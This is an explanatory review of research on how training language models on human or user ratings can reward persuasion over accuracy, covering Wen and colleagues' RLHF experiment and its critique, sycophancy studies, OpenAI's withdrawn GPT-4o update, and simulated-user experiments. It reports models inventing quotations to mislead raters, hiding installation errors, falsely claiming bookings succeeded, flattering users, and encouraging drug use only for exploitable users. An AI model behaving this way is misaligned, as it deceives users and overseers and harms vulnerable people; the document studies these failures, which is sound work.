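Persuasion may also change someone's mind without improving their rating of the answer. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, but ratings of the AI's correctness and response quality didn't measurably change. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported less investment expertise seemed easier to influence. The stocks had no correct order, so the study couldn't test whether persuasion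 made the rankings less accurate. If raters respond the same way, training on their ratings wouldn't reward every kind of persuasion.

### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

Experts checking an AI's work can miss serious errors even when they know it may be wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI judge's scores and explanations, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own scores.

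The researchers had altered some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 valid planted errors. The raters flagged 44% of these errors by marking clear disagreement, but they also flagged 10% of the scores that were close to correct. At those rates, if one in five of the judge's scores were wrong, only about half of all flags would point to a real error.

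The raters caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%). They also caught larger errors more often, flagging 55% of the four-point errors and 29% of the two-point ones.

The raters seldom changed their own scores afterwards, revising 21% where the AI judge had a planted error and 17% where it was close to correct. Keeping a score was often the right response to a planted error, since the rater had already judged the video without help. Where there was a planted error, only 17% of the revisions went in the misleading direction, or roughly 11 of 312 scores. The raters therefore missed the AI judge's errors much more often than they were misled by them. Recording their own scores first may have protected them, and someone who rates an answer directly doesn't have that protection.

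A real mistake in one of the videos tested the raters' subject knowledge, which the planted errors didn't do because Dong and colleagues had removed any that a rater couldn't check from the video alone. The narrator placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI judge caught the mistake. The raters had relevant expertise in teaching but not necessarily in biology, and their teaching experience didn't help them catch it.

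### Safety and overall preference

Experts seem to agree more when they judge something specific, such as safety, than when they decide which answer is better overall. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) compared each clinician's choices with the majority view of the other clinicians. The choices matched the majority view 80.0% of the time on safety but only 65.5% on overall preference. This suggests that developers lose some information about safety when they collect only an overall choice.

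Explanations may be particularly difficult to judge. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians ranked models' answers in triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) for safety and for the quality of their justifications. They were moderately or highly confident about safety, and agreed moderately well with one another, but they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about the justifications. This matters because a well-written justification can make an answer more convincing. It is somewhat reassuring that the clinicians at least recognised the difficulty.

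### Missing an error and preferring the answer anyway

An expert can choose a wrong answer because they missed the error, or because they saw it and still thought the answer was better. The chance of choosing the wrong answer over a correct one is

The probability that a rater chooses the wrong answer is P(misses the error) × P(chooses the wrong answer, if they miss it) + P(notices the error) × P(chooses the wrong answer, if they notice it).

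Suppose experts notice half of all errors. When they miss an error, the wrong answer's persuasive writing leads them to choose it 60% of the time. When they notice the error, they choose the wrong answer only 3% of the time, roughly as often as the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* chose an answer they had scored as less accurate. Overall, the experts would choose the wrong answer 31.5% of the time, and about 95% of those choices would come from errors they had missed.

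If these experts never chose an answer with an error they had noticed, their rate of wrong choices would fall only from 31.5% to 30%. If they noticed three-quarters of the errors instead of half, it would fall to about 17%. The 3% figure for choosing an answer despite noticing its error may well be too low, because the clinicians scored the answers they were choosing between. Even if it were 15%, missed errors would account for 80% of the wrong choices.

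Choosing an answer with a known error can also be reasonable. A doctor may prefer an answer that misdates a guideline to an error-free one that omits an urgent warning. This is a problem for training only if the developers intended the rating to measure accuracy alone, or if the model learns that such errors don't matter.

### How close the studies come

None of these studies meets all three requirements for a direct test.

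| Study | Raters judged their own field | Independent standard of correctness | Persuasiveness varied separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhassan and colleagues | Yes, clinicians | No, the raters scored accuracy themselves | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, in seven fields | No | No |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Yes, in 44 occupations | No | Partly, through new formatting instructions |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes, physicians in dermatology | Yes, an answer key | No, support varied but the researchers didn't control it |
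| Dong and colleagues | In teaching, but not always in the subject | Partly, through planted errors | No |

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would supply most of what is missing. Researchers would pair correct and incorrect recommendations with evidence that supports them, contradicts them, or only covers the same topic, or with no evidence. To test ratings as well as advice, the physicians would also need to choose between two answers. Programming would be another good field for the experiment, because unit tests can check correctness and researchers can change a program's comments and layout without changing what it does.

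## Whether training on ratings makes a model mislead its raters

If the argument about persuasive answers is right, training on ratings should make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Wen and colleagues reported this effect in an experiment with human raters. A later critique found that, in the reading part of the experiment, the reward model never saw the passages the questions were about. When the critics supplied the passages and made some other changes, training made the model much more accurate. The critics did not retest the programming part. The dispute suggests that the effect of training depends a lot on whether the person or model giving the reward can see the evidence.

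### The experiment

Wen and colleagues trained two language models of about seven billion parameters each. They rewarded DeepSeek-Coder for writing Python programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which substituted for human ratings as described earlier. Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one for each question, and the model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

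The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs with different reward models:

- **The task-specific reward model** imitated people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.
- **The general reward model** imitated the choices of people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers.

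People then judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers on Upwork and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They used a trial round to remove people who blindly agreed with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's.

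Wen and colleagues call these raters "expert human subjects". The students had training in the subject they rated, but the Upwork raters were skilled readers without specialist knowledge of the passages' subjects. The researchers say they didn't study raters of varying ability, so the experiment can't show whether specialists would have been harder to mislead.

Raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. They didn't know which version of the model had written an output, and they earned more for correct judgements. They stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

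### More approval, but not more correct answers

RLHF raised approval in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

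The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

These figures also make it possible to work out which answers received the extra approval. Approved answers are either correct or wrong, and raters' errors are either approved wrong answers or rejected correct ones. Adding approval and errors therefore counts every correct answer once and every approved wrong answer twice. If the share of correct answers stays the same,

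change in approved wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2.

As a share of all answers, wrong answers that raters approved rose by about 10.8 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 8.4 with the general reward and 14.4 in programming. Correct answers that raters approved fell by 4.8 points with the task-specific reward, rose by 1.0 with the general reward and stayed level in programming. Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers. A small change in correctness would change these estimates by only half as much.

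The raters were not good at the reading task even before RLHF, when they were wrong more than 40% of the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time with two options. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. The raters had three minutes, enough for most people to read about a fifth of it.

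The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten raters and the p-value was 0.049. Less effort doesn't explain the result either, since raters on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

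Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and had people judge 160 of the same questions for each task. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. On the reading task, though, the new reward ignored the model's argument, so training didn't reward making it more convincing.

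### How the wrong answers convinced people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model picked the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics for Britain and Australia. The rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

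The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that the quotations were real didn't expose the mistake. Its arguments were also more consistent. In one case, the earlier version switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistake easy to spot, while the trained version argued for the same wrong answer throughout.

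Some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed all three to five tests a rater had written, while the earlier version's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. Raters often looked first for lines that seemed likely to crash, such as one that might read past the end of a list, and the trained model avoided writing them. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters found them harder to follow and relied more on their tests.

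For one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier version's program passed 58.3%. The rater still approved the trained model's program, because the other program's clear structure made its mistake easy to find.

But some programs that misled raters were better than the ones they replaced. In another case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the tests, while the earlier version's passed none. The rise in false approval therefore includes some partial progress, even when the comparison is limited to problems that both versions got wrong.

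A model can mislead its raters without intending to, because training makes whatever outputs earn a high reward more likely. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activity. A similar method had been nearly perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but the probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's programs.

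### A reward model without the story

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards change a model's behaviour, called the experiment a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of the paper's ideas. Wen and colleagues had encouraged this reading by writing that the effect emerged from "standard, innocuous practices".

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They planned to build on the experiment and first ran its code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But in each run the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

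Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing information. Both reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. They therefore could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones or check which answer the passage supported, but they could still reward an argument for sounding good.

The language model was also missing most of each passage, because the code cut passages off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the answer, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. A model that answered the remaining 12% perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. The missing text alone could explain why correctness barely changed. The 56% estimate may be a little low, because GPT-4o judged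 whether a passage settled the answer "unambiguously", and a weaker clue could still improve a guess.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions. A table in the paper's appendix does list the task-specific reward model's input without a passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's input, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

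The faults in the programming setup were milder. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. But they write in the December 2025 version of their critique that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

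### The retest

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, after making several changes:

- They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the language model.
- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts.
- They told the language model to reason before choosing an answer, rather than choose first and justify the choice afterwards.
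- They told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct, and marked which quotations matched the passage.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. The training curves in the critique's appendix start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%. Guessing should give about 50%, so some of the improvement in those curves probably came from learning to finish an answer in the required format. Measured from 50%, the gain is still large, at about 20 percentage points.

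In another run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but again shortened the passages given to the language model and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance. The two runs differed mainly in access to the passage, so this is good evidence that the passage caused most of the gain.

The same run also weakens Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward combined with falling accuracy. That pattern didn't return when they took the information away again. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop it in this setup, but the researchers didn't test those two changes separately.

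Their definition is also narrower than the original finding. Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that approval rose without an improvement in correctness, not that correctness fell. A model that guesses between two options is right about half the time. Training could make its arguments more convincing while its accuracy stayed at 50%, and the critics' definition wouldn't count that as reward hacking.

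The retest had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have found the new model's remaining mistakes harder to catch. It also covered only one of the three cases. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the researchers cite their limited computing budget as a reason for not doing more. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training on raters' judgements has that effect.

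### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate raters who can't check a long article in the time they have. The first author added that the human judges in the earlier debate study hadn't seen the whole passage.

In a longer reply, published with the December 2025 version of the critique, the original authors call their experiment a "model organism", a case built to study a problem under controlled conditions. They hadn't instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, so they consider its deception of human raters unintended, even though they had chosen flawed rewards. They also argue that common training software cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones, though leading laboratories probably can.

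The reply's defence of hiding the passage from the reward model is reasonable, because people do rate answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their ratings could learn to ignore the sources too. But the judges in the debate study had help that this reward model lacked, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Cutting most of the passage from the language model's input is harder to defend as an imitation of human raters, because it limits what the model can know, whereas a rater's hurry limits only what the rater can check.

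The reply also concedes a limit on how far the result applies, since a model organism can show that an effect is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is in normal training. Wen and colleagues' original wording suggested that ordinary practice was enough to produce the effect.

The critique doesn't explain away the human results. The raters in the reading study had the passage, unlike the reward model, but they still approved more wrong answers after the language model was trained. Arguments that earned a high reward from a model without the passage also persuaded people who had too little time to read it.

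### Why hidden evidence rewards persuasion

A rater who can't see all the evidence can reward the wrong answer even if they reason perfectly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better given that belief. RLHF then trains the system to maximise how good its work looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

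One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to the user. A failure with a visible error message is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden one is worth −1, because the user discovers the problem later. The rater sees a log with no errors and thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. To this rater, the clean log is worth

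0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater prefers the clean log to one with a visible error 98% of the time. If the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, the rater would prefer the clean log only 27% of the time with full information. Training on the rater's choices therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because it makes the rater overestimate the work more.

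An expert might be more suspicious and think a clean log means success only 10% of the time. A clean log would then be worth −0.4 to them, and they would usually prefer the visible error. But they would also mark down a successful installation that leaves a clean log, because they can't tell it from a failure that leaves one. The assistant then has a reason to fill the log with proof of its success, even if this makes the log tedious to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a loss to make a good impression.

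Lang and colleagues prove that if a given course of events always looks the same to the rater, any system that maximises how good its work looks must do at least one of these things, unless its behaviour is the best possible. The proof assumes that raters respond sensibly to what they see. They consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad.

The single-rater model from earlier gives a similar result. Without access to the evidence, the reward's weight on accuracy, a, is 0. If its weight on persuasiveness is 0.8 and persuasive answers are no more likely to be accurate, picking the best of 16 answers raises persuasiveness by 1.11 standard deviations and leaves accuracy unchanged. If access to the evidence raises a to 0.8, persuasiveness still rises by 0.94 standard deviations, but accuracy rises by the same amount.

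Raters can lack this access even when they have the relevant material. The reading raters had the passage but not the time to read it. The programmers could run any test they liked, but the few simple tests they ran covered only part of what a program had to do. Specialist knowledge can make up for some missing evidence. A doctor, for example, may recognise a dangerous dose without looking it up, but would still need to look up an unfamiliar quotation to know whether it is real.

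### When only the model knows the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) hid evidence only from the rater, whereas the reading experiment hid it from both the reward model and the language model. They trained Llama 2 7B to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The model could see a table of every product's features, but the shopper had to rely on what the model said.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the shopper and the rater during training. The researchers scored each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1.

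When the rater judged the conversation before learning how the purchase turned out, satisfaction rose throughout training while the average purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained model claimed that two did. The model had been given the correct information, so a shortened text can't explain the mistake.

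Liang and colleagues then showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and purchase scores rose together, and the average purchase score ended above zero. The model could no longer gain by raising false hopes, because the outcome didn't depend on what it had said about the product. The same contrast appeared when they trained Llama 3 8B to recommend restaurants and courses. In an online study, real people who used the models trained with simulated outcomes also made better choices and were more satisfied.

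*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured false claims more directly, with Llama 3 8B as the assistant. After RLHF, when the model had no information about whether a feature was present, it explicitly claimed in 84.5% of cases that it was. It made the same claim in 67.9% of cases where its information showed that the feature was absent. Both rates were significantly higher than before training. The model also made more explicit claims, especially ones that were unlikely to be true by its internal estimate.

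These experiments support the idea that hiding evidence from raters encourages persuasion, and they don't have the reading experiment's flaw. But the shopping study relied on simulated raters during training, and on shoppers who couldn't look anything up. Most people rating an answer about a television could search for the model number, and the effect would probably be smaller if they did.

### Whether stronger models do the same

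Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats Wen and colleagues' human experiment with the same or stronger models. The retest by Chandna and colleagues comes closest for the reading experiment, and the programming experiment has no independent retest.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used QuALITY, reports a related result. In one part of the study, the researchers trained a single adviser to persuade an AI judge, and the rate at which the judge sided with the adviser rose from 36% to 50%. After training, the adviser used less evidence, and most of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first.

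The judge had learned from transcripts of other advisers, so an unfamiliar style may have caused some of its early scepticism. GPT-4o hadn't been trained as a judge, and the adviser's new habits were also less effective on it than those of models trained to debate an opponent. A model can therefore learn to persuade one judge in ways that don't work as well on another. Without a human study, it is uncertain whether they work on people.

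A better test of the reading result would train a current model twice, giving it the full passage both times but showing the passage to the reward model in only one run. People would then judge both versions, some with three minutes and some with enough time to read everything. If false approval rose only when the reward model couldn't see the passage, the missing evidence would be the likely cause. If it rose in both runs, showing the reward model the passage wouldn't be enough to protect raters.

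## Training on users' approval and on persuasiveness itself

Developers also collect ratings from their chatbots' users, who judge answers to their own questions. These users often hope for a particular answer and aren't paid to check it, so their approval is better evidence that they liked an answer than that it was correct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings. In a separate experiment, researchers selected answers only for how much they would change people's minds, and the answers became slightly less accurate.

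### How users differ from hired raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their business plan for a café is sound, and the plan underestimates the rent by half. One answer points out the mistake, while another praises the plan. A hired rater comparing the answers has instructions to follow and no stake in the café, whereas the user wrote the plan and hopes it is good.

Users also have some advantages over raters. The future café owner may know the local rents better, and will eventually find out whether the plan worked. But a rating they give right after reading the answer can't reflect that outcome. Users may also trust the answer too readily. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on AI advisers from the first conversations.

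Developers still have good reasons to want this feedback, because it is free and continuous, and satisfied users are good for business. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it is also easier to exploit than hired raters' feedback. A model usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. It has much more information about a user, who has described their problem and may have given it access to earlier conversations. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were somewhere in between, because they wrote their own messages to the model and then judged its replies.

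### What each signal measures

A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since the user may have liked the facts, the tone or a compliment. Both kinds of rating also come only from users who choose to give them.

This can make a less satisfying answer look better. Suppose 10,000 users receive a plain answer and another 10,000 receive a flattering one. The plain answer satisfies 90% of its readers, and 1% of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up. The flattering answer satisfies 80%, but 3% of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up because the compliment pleased them. With either answer, 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down.

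| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 90 | 240 |
| Thumbs-down | 50 | 100 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all ratings | 64% | 71% |

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between requests don't affect the comparison as they do thumbs ratings. The user may still choose the more agreeable answer without checking either.

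Companies also look at usage patterns, such as how often people return. Someone may come back because the last answer was useful, because they enjoy talking to the AI, or because the last answer was wrong and they need another.

Before a release, OpenAI collects all three signals in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. If the company assigns people at random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the new version caused it. But a test that measures only approval and usage can't show whether the new version's answers are more accurate.

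### Whether people prefer answers that agree with them

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when users said they liked the work. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Developers have since replaced all five models, but the study's analysis of the ratings used to train such models is still useful.

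Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference comparisons that Anthropic's raters had made in 2022. GPT-4 labelled the answers in each pair for 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred if everything else stayed the same.

Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though its exact rank depended on the method of analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so agreement gave only a modest advantage.

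Training with a weak penalty β can turn a modest advantage into a large one. Suppose an agreeable answer wins 56% of comparisons against an equally good one, and before training the model was equally likely to write either. At the theoretical optimum with β at 0.1, it would write the agreeable answer about 11 times as often.

An answer can usually agree with the user and still be true, so Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where it can't. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they prepared a convincing sycophantic answer that agreed with the user and a truthful answer that explained the mistake. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually scored the truthful explanation higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was a bare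 correction with no explanation, the reward model favoured the sycophantic answer 95% of the time.

Crowd raters also tended to prefer the truthful explanations, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up. Because they had not expressed the misconception themselves, their mistakes came from being convinced by a false answer, not from enjoying being agreed with. The comparison also favoured the false answers, because the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 sycophantic attempts but did not do the same for the truthful ones.

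Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers made the answers less likely to repeat users' mistakes. During Claude 2's training, however, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased.

In another test, the researchers prompted a model to write sycophantic answers and used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096. For the hardest misconceptions, this made the answers less sycophantic, but the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

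### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that the model behind Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Newer research on open models suggests that much of the behaviour comes from earlier stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. They compared the models after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, with the same models after preference training.

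Across three benchmarks and three model families, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The effect depended on both the model and the kind of sycophancy. For Tülu 3, preference training raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0% but reduced how often the model abandoned correct answers, from 50.9% to 45.1%.

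One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Rewarding correctness on some tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will become less agreeable on others.

These results weaken the claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the preference training in these models used pairs of answers. Human preferences may also influence the earlier stage, when developers train a model on example answers. Those answers often come from existing models, and if developers trained those models on ratings, the new model could pick up the same habits by imitation.

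*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. Models with only their initial training on text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did drop answers. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that models with only initial training abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. The two papers measure the behaviour differently, and a model that hasn't learned to hold a conversation may change its answer for reasons other than deference. Both papers found sycophancy in models whose only later training was supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be its only cause.

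Yao and colleagues also found that when a user suggested a different answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A confident but wrong user can therefore cause such a model to drop an answer it would otherwise have given reliably.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

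In that first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer post on 2 May, it explained that it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It had also added a reward signal to the training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

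OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A new signal can have this effect even if it has less weight than the old one. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable answer 0.5 lower than a candid one, while users' feedback scores it 1.5 higher. If the developers give the main signal 70% of the weight and users' feedback 30%, the agreeable answer's total lead is

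0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.10.

The model would then learn to write the agreeable answer, although the main signal still counts against it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the thumbs signal without the other changes. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour found no problems, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's "expert testers" had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

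This is a rare public case in which a developer let users' approval outweigh experts' misgivings. The experts were experienced model designers inside OpenAI who knew how the company wanted the model to behave, not doctors or lawyers checking answers in their own fields. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy during the hands-on tests. The episode suggests that people experienced in judging how a model should behave can notice a problem that approval ratings miss, but it provides no evidence about whether experts are better at catching false statements.

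Users' feedback also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI was monitoring it along with other signals over the weekend when it decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. User feedback can therefore help detect problems even if using it as a reward is risky, because a model in training adapts to whatever it is rewarded for.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

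### The advice people liked best

OpenAI did not measure whether users of the flattering GPT-4o ended up with more false beliefs. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment, comes closer to comparing what people like with what helps them. The researchers asked 98 people from Prolific to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants guessed first, then could ask for advice and change their answer. The advice came in eight styles, including a direct statement of the key fact, a step-by-step explanation, probing questions, and a style that surrounded the key fact with distracting detail.

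Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% afterwards, but the most helpful styles weren't the most popular. Participants ranked the distracting style highest, though it raised accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, an increase that chance could explain. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by about 22 points and the direct statement also helped a lot, but participants ranked both in the middle.

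Advice containing deliberate absurdities raised accuracy by about 18 points. One participant complained about its claim that a baseball player had played underwater ping pong for several teams. The advice contained the right information but looked unreliable, and participants didn't rank it highly. They liked advice that was short and easy to follow, and many disliked questions. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't clearly improve their accuracy.

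Participants learned after every claim whether they were right, which most chatbot users don't, yet their preferences still didn't follow accuracy. But the experiment was exploratory. Each style appeared with only five claims, always the same five, so some styles may have had claims that were easier to judge. The researchers wrote the advice by hand, and nobody trained a model on the participants' rankings.

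### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model usually played the users and rated the answers. The researchers turned the best and worst ratings into something like thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and trained the model on these individual ratings, not comparisons between answers.

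In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about harmful temptations such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

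Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only 2% of users in the second setting exploitable. The model learned to encourage just those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The user descriptions often hinted that the exploitable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without such direct hints.

A short calculation explains why a small minority can be enough. Suppose exploitable users give harmful advice +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. The average reward for each strategy is then:

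| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice for everyone | −0.96 |
| Good advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Harmful advice only for exploitable users | 1.00 |

The third strategy is possible only if the model can tell users apart. If hired raters had the same mixture of tastes and the model knew nothing about them, giving everyone good advice would earn the highest reward. Once the model began targeting people, its average rating would rise, so the new version would look better to its developers.

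Standard tests didn't detect the problem. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model on tests for toxic language and on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. To fix the booking chatbot, researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

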